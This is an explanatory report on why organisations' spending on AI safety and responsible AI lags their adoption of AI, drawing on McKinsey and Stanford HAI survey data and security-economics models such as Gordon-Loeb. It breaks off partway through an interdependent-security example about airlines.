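# Why organisations' spending on AI safety lags their adoption of AI, and what the data show

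## What a lag in safety investment is, and how the explanations can be told apart

Organisations tend to start using artificial intelligence (AI) before they pay for protection against its failures. For example, a wholesaler might give an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks on its own, access to its payment system in January so that it can pay suppliers' invoices. The company doesn't write rules for supervising the agent until the following January, when it sets how much the agent may pay without a person's approval, who reads the payment log, and who can switch the agent off. For the year in between, the agent can move money and nobody is assigned to watch it.

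The wholesaler is fictional but its position is plausible. Before it can pay anyone, an agent may need account balances, invoices and merchant credentials, as the news site TechInformed points out. *As the Use Agentic AI Increases, Governance Frameworks Stagnate* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 74% of companies planned to use AI agents within two years, while 21% had a mature way of governing them. Only 23% were using agents even moderately at the time, so governance lags much further behind planned use than behind current use, although the 21% and the 23% may not be the same firms. Many large firms also limit what agents can do. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* covers a May 2026 survey of 60 technology executives at large US companies, most of which let agents look things up but not act. Before asking why safety lags,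 one therefore has to specify which measure of safety is being compared with which measure of adoption.

### Safety investment, adoption and who does each

Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that an organisation spends to prevent, detect or limit harm from AI systems. At the wholesaler, it would include the hours someone spends reading the payment log. Capability adoption means putting AI systems into use, or giving those already in use more power and independence. Raising the agent's payment limit from $500 to $50,000 counts as adoption even though it doesn't change the company's budget.

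Surveys mostly ask about responsible AI, a term broader than AI safety that covers policies, roles and controls for keeping AI use safe, fair and lawful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, also includes explainability and environmental sustainability under the term. A responsible-AI budget may therefore include much that is not safety investment.

Two kinds of organisation do the spending, deployers and frontier developers. A deployer uses AI systems, usually ones that someone else built. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. A frontier developer trains the most capable general AI models. California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and adds duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according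 to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A company can be both, for example when a developer uses its own model in-house.

A deployer can limit a model's permissions and check its output, while the developer can change the model itself and so fix a problem for every customer at once. Their incentives also differ. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), accidents cost the deploying firms money and affect the developer only through the fees those firms will pay. Because of these differences, evidence about deployers, which makes up most of the survey record, can't be applied to frontier developers without further argument.

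### Four things people call a lag

One meaning of a lag is the mitigation gap, which is the share of organisations that call a risk relevant minus the share that say they act on it. In the survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey in 2025, 44% of respondents considered autonomous or unintended actions by AI a relevant risk and 29% said they were actively mitigating it, a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap is easy to misread because it shrinks both when more firms act and when fewer firms consider the risk relevant. It can also be negative. In 2024, 9% of respondents reported mitigating risks to physical safety but only 6% called those risks relevant, so some respondents were mitigating a risk they did not call relevant.

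In a different case, safety investment grows more slowly than adoption. Suppose the wholesaler's AI budget rises from $1 million to $4 million while its safety investment rises from $50,000 to $100,000. Safety investment has doubled, but the safety share, meaning safety investment as a fraction of a stated total (here the AI budget), has fallen from 5% to 2.5%. Economists describe such a relation with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. Here it is about 0.5, because safety investment grows with the square root of the budget, doubling when the budget quadruples. If the elasticity is below 1, the safety share falls as the budget grows.

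Whether the wholesaler is now less safe depends on what the money buys. Protection per agent has dropped if every agent needs its own supervisor, but the company may be better protected than before if one monitoring system can watch forty agents as easily as ten. Research on responsible AI has also grown in volume while remaining a small share of the field. By Stanford HAI's count, six leading AI conferences accepted 329 papers on the subject in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025, yet such papers still made up only about 8% of the total at the four general conferences among them. The size of a lag also depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The consultancy KPMG reports that the proportion of organisations deploying agents rose from 12% in 2024 to 54% in early 2026, and that the proportion requiring a person to validate agents' output rose from 22% to 63% in the year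 to early 2026. The two rose almost equally in percentage points, by 42 and 41, but the first reached four and a half times its starting level and the second not quite three times.

Delay is the time between adopting a capability and putting the matching safeguard in place. For the wholesaler it is twelve months. Measuring it requires the dates of both events for the same system, which yearly percentages don't include.

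For policy, the most relevant meaning of a lag is a shortfall against the best level of spending. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide*, explains that in computer security each further dollar of protection tends to prevent less loss than the one before, so at some point another dollar costs more than it saves. The private optimum is the level of spending that minimises the firm's own total cost, counting both the protection and the losses that remain. The social optimum is the level that minimises the total cost to everyone, including the firm.

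A delay in safety spending is not necessarily a shortfall. Suppose that in its first year the agent handles only $200,000 of small invoices and misdirects 2% of the money, a loss of $4,000. Proper supervision costs $50,000 a year and would prevent three quarters of the loss, or $3,000. In the second year the agent handles $10 million, so the expected loss is $200,000 and the same supervision saves $150,000. The company does best by waiting a year. But if the agent's first-year errors also expose suppliers' bank details and cost the suppliers $80,000, of which supervision would have prevented $60,000, then supervision would have saved the company and its suppliers $63,000 in total for $50,000. Waiting a year is still best for the company, but first-year safety spending is now below the social optimum. The suppliers' loss is an externality, a loss that falls on people other than the one whose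 decision caused it.

The example also assumes that supervision costs no more if it comes late, which is doubtful. Moore recalls that Microsoft put off serious work on security until Windows dominated its market, and then delivered the more secure version, Vista, late and over budget. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of AI and cyber risk in which waiting has another drawback, because a firm that builds its controls first can put more capable systems to productive use.

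### Five explanations and what would count against each

There is no shortfall to explain if spending is already near the social optimum or if the lag comes from how it was measured. If there is a real shortfall, five explanations are possible.

| Explanation | Why spending lags | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses that fall on others | The firm pays for protection while customers, suppliers or the public carry much of the harm | Spending rises when a law or contract shifts the loss onto the firm, with the technology unchanged | Spending lags just as far for risks whose losses fall on the firm itself |
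| Unseen risk | Managers do not know how likely or how costly a failure is | Spending jumps after a visible incident, including one at another firm | Firms that have measured a risk and rank it high still do not pay |
| Unclear ownership | Everyone assumes that safety is another department's job | Spending rises once a named person holds the task and the budget | Firms with a named owner spend no more than similar firms without one |
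| Missing skills and tools | The firm is willing to pay but cannot find the people or the methods | Safety posts stay vacant and safety budgets go unspent | Failures continue where known methods and trained staff were at hand |
| Competition | Caution costs time, and rivals take the customers | Spending falls when rivals multiply | Spending holds or rises when rivals multiply, or firms without rivals lag as far |

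The lag alone does not show which explanation is correct. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* lists several frictions inside firms, including the cost of redesigning access rights, resistance from operating units and the difficulty of auditing what an AI system may do. In the paper's model, it doesn't matter which friction is present, because each lets capability grow faster than control. Telling the explanations apart requires finding a case where only one condition changed and checking whether spending changed too.

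Moore gives an example from banking in the 1990s. American banks had to refund customers for disputed card transactions, while British banks could often blame the customer for carelessness with a PIN. Britain had more fraud per head, although the technology was much the same in both countries. This is what we would expect if firms neglect losses that fall on others, though the two countries differed in more than their refund rules.

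The jump in safety spending after an incident does not clearly support one explanation, because an incident can change several things at once. It alerts managers to a risk they may not have seen, but it may also bring a fine that makes the firm bear the loss, or lead the board to put someone in charge of safety. An incident at another company in the same industry is a better test of whether managers had missed the risk, because it changes what they know and leaves most other things unchanged. The explanations also overlap in the policy literature. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes weak incentives to harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and to harms that fall on third parties. A harm that is hard to trace fits both the unseen-risk explanation and the explanation that others bear the loss.

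Missing skills and low priority are hard to tell apart as explanations for the lag. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. In more than 120 of them, practitioners lacked expertise or training for responsible-AI work. Companies ranked that work below other AI development in more than 120 as well, so at least 80 or so studies must report both problems. A company that ranks safety low will not train anyone in it, so the low priority may cause the lack of skills. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This is evidence against a shortage of methods, but weaker evidence against a shortage of skills, because a firm may employ nobody who can use the existing methods.

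Theories disagree most about the explanation based on competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals. Tsoy derives nearly the opposite for deployers. Competition among them generally pushes safety investment above the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit, while the company supplying the model may invest too little. Tsoy judges both by industry profit rather than social welfare, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Even so, the prediction that safety spending falls as rivals multiply should be tested separately for deployers and frontier developers.

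### What surveys can show, and which way cause runs

Most of the available figures come from repeated cross-sections, which are surveys that ask a new sample the same questions each time. One example is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from DSIT, the British ministry for science and technology. A panel surveys the same respondents each time, so it can show how each one changes. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), now in its fifth year, is a panel of medium and large businesses and richer charities.

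If 40 firms in 100 have a certain safeguard one year and 45 have it the next, five firms may have added it, or twenty may have added it while fifteen let it lapse. A cross-section gives the same result in both cases, and only a panel can tell them apart. In the British panel, organisations taking up at least one of the main security standards outweighed those dropping out by only 31% to 20%. Panels lose members, however. In the latest wave, 70% of the organisations were returning ones, and the UK government filled the rest with a fresh sample. If firms with a stable security team are more likely to stay in, the panel will make security practices look more stable than they are across the economy.

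Both kinds of survey rely on what organisations say about themselves. The security firm NCC Group notes that the British breaches survey captures only incidents that organisations could identify and were willing to report. The government's panel analysts therefore treat the resilience of an organisation with no reported incidents as unknown. Such an organisation may be well defended, may have been lucky, or may not be looking for incidents.

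Safety spending and incidents often rise together, which makes it hard to judge whether the spending works by comparing the two. Woods and Böhme's *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, shows how simple statistics can link more security spending to more break-ins when researchers ignore how exposed a firm is and how much attackers want to get in. Firms also often spend because they have just had a breach, and a firm that pays for monitoring will find incidents that other firms miss.

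*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, addresses this problem using a survey of Israeli businesses. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents. But Israel's cyber directorate had issued guidance in June 2017, and firms that said they had fully implemented it had probably taken many of their precautions before 2019, the earliest year for which they reported incidents. The researchers therefore used full implementation to estimate the effect of precautions among the 993 firms that knew of the guidance, and found that more precautions were associated with fewer incidents. For large firms with high revenue that sold online and used cloud services, adopting all six basic precautions, such as two-factor authentication and prompt updates, reduced the estimated chance of having to handle an incident within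 a year from 80% to 42%. Firms that follow guidance in full may also be more careful in other ways, in which case the estimate overstates the effect of the precautions. Few studies of responsible AI use designs of this kind. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues collected, 106 relied on interviews and two ran controlled experiments.

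## What repeated surveys show about AI use and risk mitigation

McKinsey has surveyed companies about their use of AI since 2017, and since 2019 it has also asked which AI risks they are working to reduce. Most respondents are new each year, so the results are repeated cross-sections. They are useful because they cover both adoption and risk mitigation in the same survey, during the years when generative AI arrived.

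### How far AI use has spread

In 2017, 20% of respondents reported that their organisation had adopted AI, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) puts the latest figure at 89%. McKinsey changed its definition of adoption three times over that period.

| Years | What counted as using AI | Share of respondents |
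|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI in a core part of the business, or at scale | 20% |
| 2018–2019 | At least one AI capability built into processes or products | 47%, 58% |
| 2020–2024 | AI adopted in at least one business function | 50%, 56%, 50%, 55%, then 72% and 78% in two surveys in 2024 |
| 2025–2026 | Regular use of AI in at least one business function | 88%, 89% |

The largest jump, 27 points between 2017 and 2018, coincided with a looser definition. McKinsey also reworded the question in the year the figure fell from 58% to 50%, so the fall probably doesn't mean that companies abandoned AI. The wording changed again when the figure rose from 78% to 88%, but "regular use" sounds stricter than "adopted", and stricter wording would have lowered the figure.

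The fastest rise in AI use under a single definition was from 55% of organisations in 2023 to 78% in 2024. Generative AI accounts for much of that increase. The share of organisations using it went from 33% to 71% over the same period and reached 79% in 2025, according to McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale*.

Nearly nine in ten organisations already count as AI users, so that share has little room to rise, and recent growth has been in how much companies do with AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) reported that most organisations had not yet built AI deeply into their workflows. A year later, 44% of organisations using AI were scaling it across the enterprise, the stage after experiments and pilots, up from 38%. The share using AI in three or more business functions rose from 51% to 56%.

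Agents spread faster, but only at large companies. Tinkoff and colleagues found that among respondents from companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year. At smaller companies it stayed at 22%. When a company that uses a chatbot hands some of the work to an agent, the adoption rate doesn't change, because the company already counted as a user. However, the company's exposure to AI failures may have grown considerably.

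### Mitigation since 2019

In 2019, 62% of respondents at organisations using AI considered cybersecurity a relevant AI risk and 48% reported working to mitigate it, a mitigation gap of 14 points. In 2020 the figures were 62% and 51%, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2020* (2020). For explainability, the ability to explain how a model reaches its decisions, the gap narrowed from 20 points to 16 because more firms acted. For personal privacy, it narrowed from 15 points to 9 because the share calling privacy a relevant risk fell from 45% to 39%, while the share working to mitigate it stayed at 30%.

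In developed economies, the share of respondents who called cybersecurity a relevant AI risk then fell from 63% in 2020 to 57% in 2021. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2021* (2021) described steeper declines in emerging economies, in both concern and mitigation. When asked why they had not addressed some relevant risks, respondents most often said they lacked the capacity to address them all. Some, more often in emerging economies, said formal assessments had shown that mitigation would cost more than an incident. If those assessments were right, leaving the risks unaddressed was sensible, at least for the firms themselves.

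In the 2022 edition of its AI survey, McKinsey wrote that AI use had increased but that there had been "no substantial increases in reported mitigation of any AI-related risks" since 2019. Michael Chui, a McKinsey partner who worked on the survey, told the technology news site VentureBeat that he had expected more companies to recognise and manage the risks by then (*McKinsey state of AI 2022 highlights stubborn adoption plateau*).

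This is the clearest statement of a lag in the series, but its evidence on adoption is weaker than it looks. Over the same three years, the adoption rate fell from 58% to 50%, while the average number of AI capabilities, such as computer vision, that an organisation used rose from 2.3 in 2019 to 3.8 in 2022. McKinsey had also expanded the list of capabilities it offered respondents, from nine in 2018 to fifteen in 2022, and a longer list tends to produce a higher count. AI use probably did deepen, since the tools were improving and spending was up, but these figures don't show how far it outpaced mitigation.

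Reported mitigation dropped in 2023. According to McKinsey's *An inside look at how businesses are—or are not—managing AI risk*, 38% of respondents were managing cybersecurity risks, down from 51% a year earlier, and 32% were taking measures against inaccuracy. Firms new to AI would have had little time to build defences, which could explain part of the drop but not all of it. The adoption rate rose only from 50% to 55% that year, so even if no newcomers had any protection and the older users had kept theirs, the cybersecurity figure would have fallen only to about 46%. More likely, respondents were now thinking of generative AI and of risks that their existing controls couldn't address.

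Mitigation had recovered by 2025, when respondents reported acting on an average of four risks, up from two in 2022, according to the trade news site IT Brief UK. The adoption rate rose from 50% to 88% over the same period, so by this measure mitigation grew faster than adoption, the reverse of what McKinsey had reported in 2022. However, the 2020 edition listed ten risks and the 2026 edition fifteen, so if the list had already grown by 2025, some of the increase in mitigation may come from the extra options.

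The 2026 figures can't easily extend the series. Tinkoff and colleagues published the share of organisations working to mitigate each risk but not the share calling it relevant, so the gap between the two can't be calculated. They also split cybersecurity into two risks, attacks on technical vulnerabilities and the deception of employees, where earlier editions had one. Finally, they separated the results for 92 "high performers" from those for everyone else. These are the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and describe its value as significant. High performers were much more likely than others to be working to mitigate unauthorised or unintended actions by AI, but they were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most business functions, so they had more to protect against.

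### The gap, risk by risk

A second survey, by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, recorded both concern about AI risks and efforts to mitigate them in two successive waves. Stanford HAI labels the waves 2024 and 2025. The second covered about 500 organisations and ran from December 2025 to January 2026. Its respondents were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The table covers the ten risks that at least a quarter of respondents called relevant in the second wave. Its last column divides the share mitigating each risk by the share calling it relevant.

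| Risk | Relevant, 2024 → 2025 (%) | Mitigating, 2024 → 2025 (%) | Gap (points) | Mitigating as % of relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60 → 74 | 55 → 71 | 5 → 3 | 92 → 96 |
| Cybersecurity | 66 → 72 | 53 → 61 | 13 → 11 | 80 → 85 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63 → 63 | 50 → 53 | 13 → 10 | 79 → 84 |
| Personal privacy | 60 → 54 | 46 → 44 | 14 → 10 | 77 → 81 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 57 → 51 | 38 → 40 | 19 → 11 | 67 → 78 |
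| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44 (2025 only) | 29 | 15 | 66 |
| Organisational reputation | 45 → 37 | 31 → 29 | 14 → 8 | 69 → 78 |
| Explainability | 40 → 36 | 26 → 23 | 14 → 13 | 65 → 64 |
| Equity and fairness | 34 → 30 | 29 → 22 | 5 → 8 | 85 → 73 |
| Resource misuse | 27 (2025 only) | 18 | 9 | 67 |

For 11 of the 13 risks that appeared in both waves, the gap narrowed between the share of respondents who called the risk relevant and the share who were mitigating it. For inaccuracy and cybersecurity, both shares rose, but the share mitigating the risk rose slightly more. The privacy gap shrank by four percentage points even though mitigation fell by two points, because the share calling the risk relevant fell by six. The gap for intellectual property shrank by eight points, six of which came from falling concern.

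The gaps across the 13 risks totalled 125 points in 2024 and 96 in 2025. Of that 29-point drop, 15 points came from fewer respondents calling risks relevant and 14 from more respondents acting on them. Mitigation rose by a combined 24 points for inaccuracy and cybersecurity, but fell by a combined 10 points across the other eleven risks. Respondents mention inaccuracy and cybersecurity most, and a firm is likely to be harmed by both itself, through wrong answers in its own work and break-ins to its own systems. Mitigation of equity and fairness risks, which mainly harm applicants, customers and other outsiders, fell by seven points. This fits the idea that firms neglect losses borne by others, though one pair of surveys is weak evidence for it.

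The reason concern fell is unclear. Firms may stop calling a risk relevant once they have dealt with it, in which case the fall is good news. Stanford HAI and McKinsey also added two risks to the list in the second wave, unintended actions and resource misuse, which may have drawn attention away from the risks already listed.

The widest gap, 15 points, is for autonomous or unintended actions, the risk most closely tied to agents, which large companies were adopting quickly. Stanford HAI's figures show smaller gaps for intellectual property (11 points) and privacy (10 points), although McKinsey singled these out as the areas where mitigation lagged most. McKinsey's description fits the first wave better, when intellectual property had the widest gap, at 19 points. Measured as a ratio, unintended actions stand out less, because explainability does slightly worse and resource misuse about the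 same.

Many of the changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance. With 500 respondents, chance alone can move a share near 50% by about four points in either direction, and the difference between two samples of that size by about six. Concern about inaccuracy and mitigation of it both rose by much more than that. Cybersecurity mitigation rose, and fairness mitigation fell, by somewhat more. The two-point lead of unintended actions over explainability could be due to chance.

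The gap is also only a minimum for the share of firms that see a risk and do nothing. For inaccuracy in 2025, that share was 3% if everyone who mitigated the risk also called it relevant. But the 2024 answers on physical safety showed that some firms mitigate risks they don't call relevant, and in the gap each of these firms offsets one that recognises a risk without acting. The share could be as high as 29% if everyone who was not mitigating inaccuracy considered it relevant. For unintended actions, the range is 15% to 44%. Stanford HAI and McKinsey could show the exact shares by publishing how many respondents gave each combination of answers.

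A firm can worry about unintended actions by AI agents before it has any agents, so a wide gap between concern and mitigation doesn't necessarily indicate carelessness. In mid-2025, 27% of respondents at large companies and 22% at smaller ones said their companies were scaling agents. Around the end of that year, 29% of respondents in the responsible-AI survey said their companies were mitigating unintended actions. Nearly every firm running agents at scale may have been addressing the risk, and the gap may consist of firms still holding back. Respondents cited security and risk concerns more often than any other obstacle to scaling agents. But the two surveys reached different people, and the figures are equally consistent with cautious firms doing most of the mitigation while the heaviest users of agents did little.

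If firms hold agents back until they have safeguards, mitigation should have risen as agent use jumped to 40% of large companies by mid-2026. If they adopt agents first, the gap between the share calling the risk relevant and the share mitigating it should have widened. The 2026 edition of McKinsey's global survey was well timed to test this, but it doesn't give the share calling the risk relevant, so it can't show which of the two readings is right.

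### Budgets and maturity scores

A firm counts as mitigating a risk no matter how much it spends, so Stanford HAI and McKinsey also asked how much organisations expected to invest in responsible AI, including specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. Of the companies with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% planned to invest at least $25 million and 22% planned to invest at least $50 million. The other 59% planned to invest less than $25 million, which is about 0.08% of revenue for a company with revenue of exactly $30 billion and a smaller share for a larger company.

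Smaller companies planned smaller budgets, but not proportionally smaller ones. Among companies with less than $1 billion in revenue, 80% expected to spend under $5 million. A company with revenue of $200 million that spends $1 million is spending 0.5% of its revenue, six times the share that $25 million represents at a $30 billion company. Typical revenue is about five times as high at companies with $10–30 billion in revenue as at those with $1–10 billion, while the median budget is roughly $6 million compared with $4 million. This suggests that responsible-AI spending rises much less than proportionally with company size. The revenue bands are too wide for a precise estimate, and comparing large and small firms in one year can't show what happens when a single firm grows. Fixed costs may explain part of the pattern, since a company needs only one AI policy however many people it employs.

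Responsible-AI budgets can also look small next to revenue because most of a large company's revenue has nothing to do with AI. Comparing them with AI budgets would be more informative, but the surveys don't allow this because the figures on AI spending come from different respondents. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 28% of organisations spent more than 10% of their information and communication technology budget on AI. Assume that a company with $30 billion in revenue spends 3% of it, or $900 million, on technology, and a tenth of that on AI. Its AI budget is then $90 million, and a responsible-AI budget of $25 million would equal about 28% of that but only 0.08% of revenue.

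The budgets are also expectations, and McKinsey's respondents have forecast their own companies' actions poorly before. In the 2025 global survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026, 14% reported that it had. Forecasts of responsible-AI spending may be more or less accurate, but no one has yet published a comparison of planned and actual spending.

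McKinsey also scores the maturity of each organisation's responsible-AI practices from 1 to 4. At level 1 an organisation has developed basic practices, at level 2 it is integrating them, at level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 it runs a comprehensive programme that anticipates problems. The average rose from 2.0 in the first wave to 2.3 in the second. Organisations in the Asia-Pacific region, excluding China, scored highest at 2.5. Latin America improved most, from 1.8 to 2.2, and North America least, from 2.1 to 2.2. The typical organisation is therefore still integrating its practices, while nearly nine in ten already use AI regularly.

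The two averages are not quite comparable because McKinsey added a component to the score in the second wave, the governance and control of agents. This component, strategy and general governance were the weakest, with only about 30% of organisations reaching level 3 in each. If McKinsey counted the new component in the average, it lowered the second score, and practices other than agent controls improved by more than 0.3.

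Maturity may also rise without much change in protection. Between the two waves, the share of respondents whose organisation had no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, while mitigation of privacy, explainability and fairness risks slipped. Some organisations may have written a policy without carrying it out, since writing one is cheaper.

### How much the surveys can bear

All of these figures depend on what respondents report about their own employers. Respondents to the responsible-AI survey know the subject well, but many run the programmes they describe, so they have a reason to report that something is being done. McKinsey's global survey covers people at all levels, who have less reason to overstate what the programme does but may know less about it. Both problems probably affect the mitigation figures more than the adoption figures, because an employee can see whether colleagues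 use a chatbot more easily than whether anyone tests its answers. If so, mitigation lags further behind adoption than the surveys suggest.

Drawing a new sample for each survey also matters more for the results on mitigation than for those on AI use. AI use has risen so much since 2023 that no plausible change in who answered could explain the increase. But a change in respondents could explain a two-point change in the share of firms mitigating risks, and so small a change might also hide many firms starting and many stopping. Of the 1,719 people in McKinsey's 2026 global survey, 552 had also taken part in 2025. Tinkoff and colleagues checked their results on workforce changes against this group and found the same pattern. The group's mitigation answers could be analysed in a similar way, as a small panel covering about a third of the sample.

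McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells advice on AI to the kind of company it surveys. Evidence that a gap exists, and that closing it brings benefits, helps to sell that advice. McKinsey concluded that responsible-AI spending is "not a tax on innovation" because organisations with larger budgets for it report more benefit from AI, but those organisations are mostly very large and may differ in many other ways. Its ten main findings include the fact that mitigation lags awareness for nearly every risk, but omit the fact that the gap narrowed for 11 of the 13 risks that can be compared. The commercial interest is therefore easier to see in the choice of findings than in the underlying percentages, which Stanford HAI has published, so readers can calculate the gaps themselves.

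A smaller problem is that McKinsey labels the survey of December 2025 and January 2026 as 2026, while Stanford HAI labels it 2025. The same rise in maturity from 2.0 to 2.3 therefore appears as 2025 to 2026 in McKinsey's publication and 2024 to 2025 in Stanford HAI's. Readers comparing the two could mistake it for two separate improvements, or conclude that maturity was both 2.0 and 2.3 in 2025.

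Academic research independent of McKinsey supports the general direction of McKinsey's findings. Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that responsible-AI work ranked below other AI development. But those studies cover people who build AI, so they can't confirm the size of any gap among the far larger number of companies that only use it.

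## When a small safety budget is rational for the firm but too small for everyone else

Some companies in McKinsey's 2021 survey left AI risks unaddressed because they had calculated that mitigation would cost more than an incident. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the standard model in computer security economics for checking this kind of calculation. It models how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of information, such as a customer list, to minimise its own total cost. The model also applies to other assets, including an AI agent with access to a company's payments.

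### How much a well-informed firm would spend

The potential loss, L, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on protection, in which case its expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the probability that an attempt succeeds to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers it, but by less than the dollar before.

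Spending z prevents an expected loss of (v − S(z, v))L. The firm chooses the z that maximises this benefit minus the cost, (v − S(z, v))L − z. It should therefore keep spending until the next dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss.

One of Gordon and Loeb's formulas for S is, in its simplest form, v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If v is 0.5 and α is one per million dollars, the first million halves the chance of a breach from 50% to 25%, while the second lowers it only to about 17%. With z and L in millions of dollars, the best amount to spend is √(0.5L) − 1, or nothing if that is negative.

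| Potential loss (L) | Expected loss without spending | Best amount to spend | Spending as % of expected loss | Chance of a breach after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1 million | $0 | 0% | 50% |
| $8 million | $4 million | $1 million | 25% | 25% |
| $10 million | $5 million | $1.24 million | 24.7% | 22% |
| $40 million | $20 million | $3.47 million | 17.4% | 11% |

When the potential loss is $2 million, the firm expects to lose $1 million, but its best choice is still to spend nothing on protection. The first dollar spent would prevent only a dollar of loss, and each later dollar would prevent less. A company in this position may know exactly how large its risk is, call it relevant in a survey and take no action. It then adds to the mitigation gap even though its decision is rational.

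Above this threshold, spending grows faster than the potential loss until the loss reaches $8 million, and more slowly than the loss after that. For example, when the loss quadruples from $10 million to $40 million, the best budget rises only 2.8 times. The elasticity of spending with respect to the loss is about 0.9 at $10 million and 0.64 at $40 million, and it approaches 0.5 for very large losses. If a company's potential losses grow in step with its AI budget, the share it spends on safety will eventually fall, even if the company is perfectly informed and bears every loss itself. A falling safety share is therefore not in itself evidence of neglect, though measured cybersecurity budgets can show whether firms behave this way.

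Gordon and Loeb's other formula, S = v^(αz+1), gives the less intuitive result that a firm should spend nothing to protect systems that are either very secure or very insecure. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, protection is worth buying only if v lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, an affordable amount of protection barely changes the odds of a breach. However, the model assumes the firm keeps the system, while a company with a hopelessly insecure AI agent can also choose not to use it.

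For both formulas, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. The best budget is often much lower. In the general version of the first formula, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, the ceiling is 25% when β is 1, as in the table, and 30% when β is 2. It approaches 37% as β grows.

The limit doesn't hold for every formula that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a counterexample in which the best budget can approach 50% of the expected loss. Dropping a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve brings the figure arbitrarily close to 100%. The limit can also fail if attackers choose their own spending strategically. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*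 (2022) models this case and finds that a rational firm may spend as much as the whole potential loss.

The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much a company should spend on AI safety. Willemson also points out there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's formulas matches real breaches. The threshold and the slowing growth are more robust, since both also appear in the simplest version of Willemson's formula, where a fixed sum buys complete security. In that version, a firm spends nothing to prevent small losses and never needs to spend more than the fixed sum, however large the loss.

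### When other people bear part of the loss

Suppose the potential loss is $40 million, of which the firm would bear $10 million and its customers and suppliers the rest. The firm considers only its own $10 million and spends $1.24 million on safety, about a third of the $3.47 million that would be best counting everyone's losses. Raising its budget to $3.47 million would save customers and suppliers about $3.4 million but leave the firm about $1.1 million worse off, even after allowing for the reduction in its own losses.

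Because of the threshold, a firm that bears only $2 million of the $40 million spends nothing at all, although the social optimum is still $3.47 million. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) made the same general argument about computer security, warning that externalities may make it rational for private firms to invest too little.

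Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors added outsiders' losses to the model in 2015. With the original formulas, the socially best budget is at most 37% of the total expected loss, so each extra dollar of expected loss to outsiders raises that limit by about 37 cents. A particular firm's shortfall depends on how much of the loss the firm bears and how much protection its money buys, so it can't be worked out from the limit alone.

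Externalities can also lead firms to adopt too much technology. Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*, give the example of utilities that send control messages over the internet. This saves the utilities money, but their customers bear most of the loss if the service fails. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* reports a similar result for AI. In its model, firms deploy capable AI at or above the socially best level when part of the loss from a breach falls on outsiders. A gap between adoption and safety can therefore come from too much adoption as well as from too little safety investment.

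Testing whether externalities matter requires data on incidents as well as budgets. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore note that British banks, which could often blame customers for card fraud, spent more on security than American banks but suffered more fraud. They attribute the surge in fraud to bank staff who became careless because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. A company using AI could likewise have a large responsible-AI budget and poor protection.

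A deployer may also spend little because its supplier has already done the work. Tsoy models one AI provider and several deployers, using a cost formula of the same mathematical form as Gordon and Loeb's. When the provider invests more in safety, each deployer invests less, sometimes nothing, but total protection never falls. The provider may still invest too little, because its work protects every deployer and it recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. A deployer's small budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the provider spends.

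### When safety depends on what other firms do

So far we have assumed that a firm's safety depends only on its own spending. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies risks that can also come from other firms. Its main example is an airline that can screen the bags it checks in but not those transferred from another airline.

In an example with two airlines, an unscreened bag that an airline checks in itself has a 20% chance of causing it a $1,000 loss. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10% chance that one of its bags causes the loss. Screening costs $185. The table gives one airline's total expected cost for each combination of their choices.

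| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **This airline screens** | $185 | $285 |
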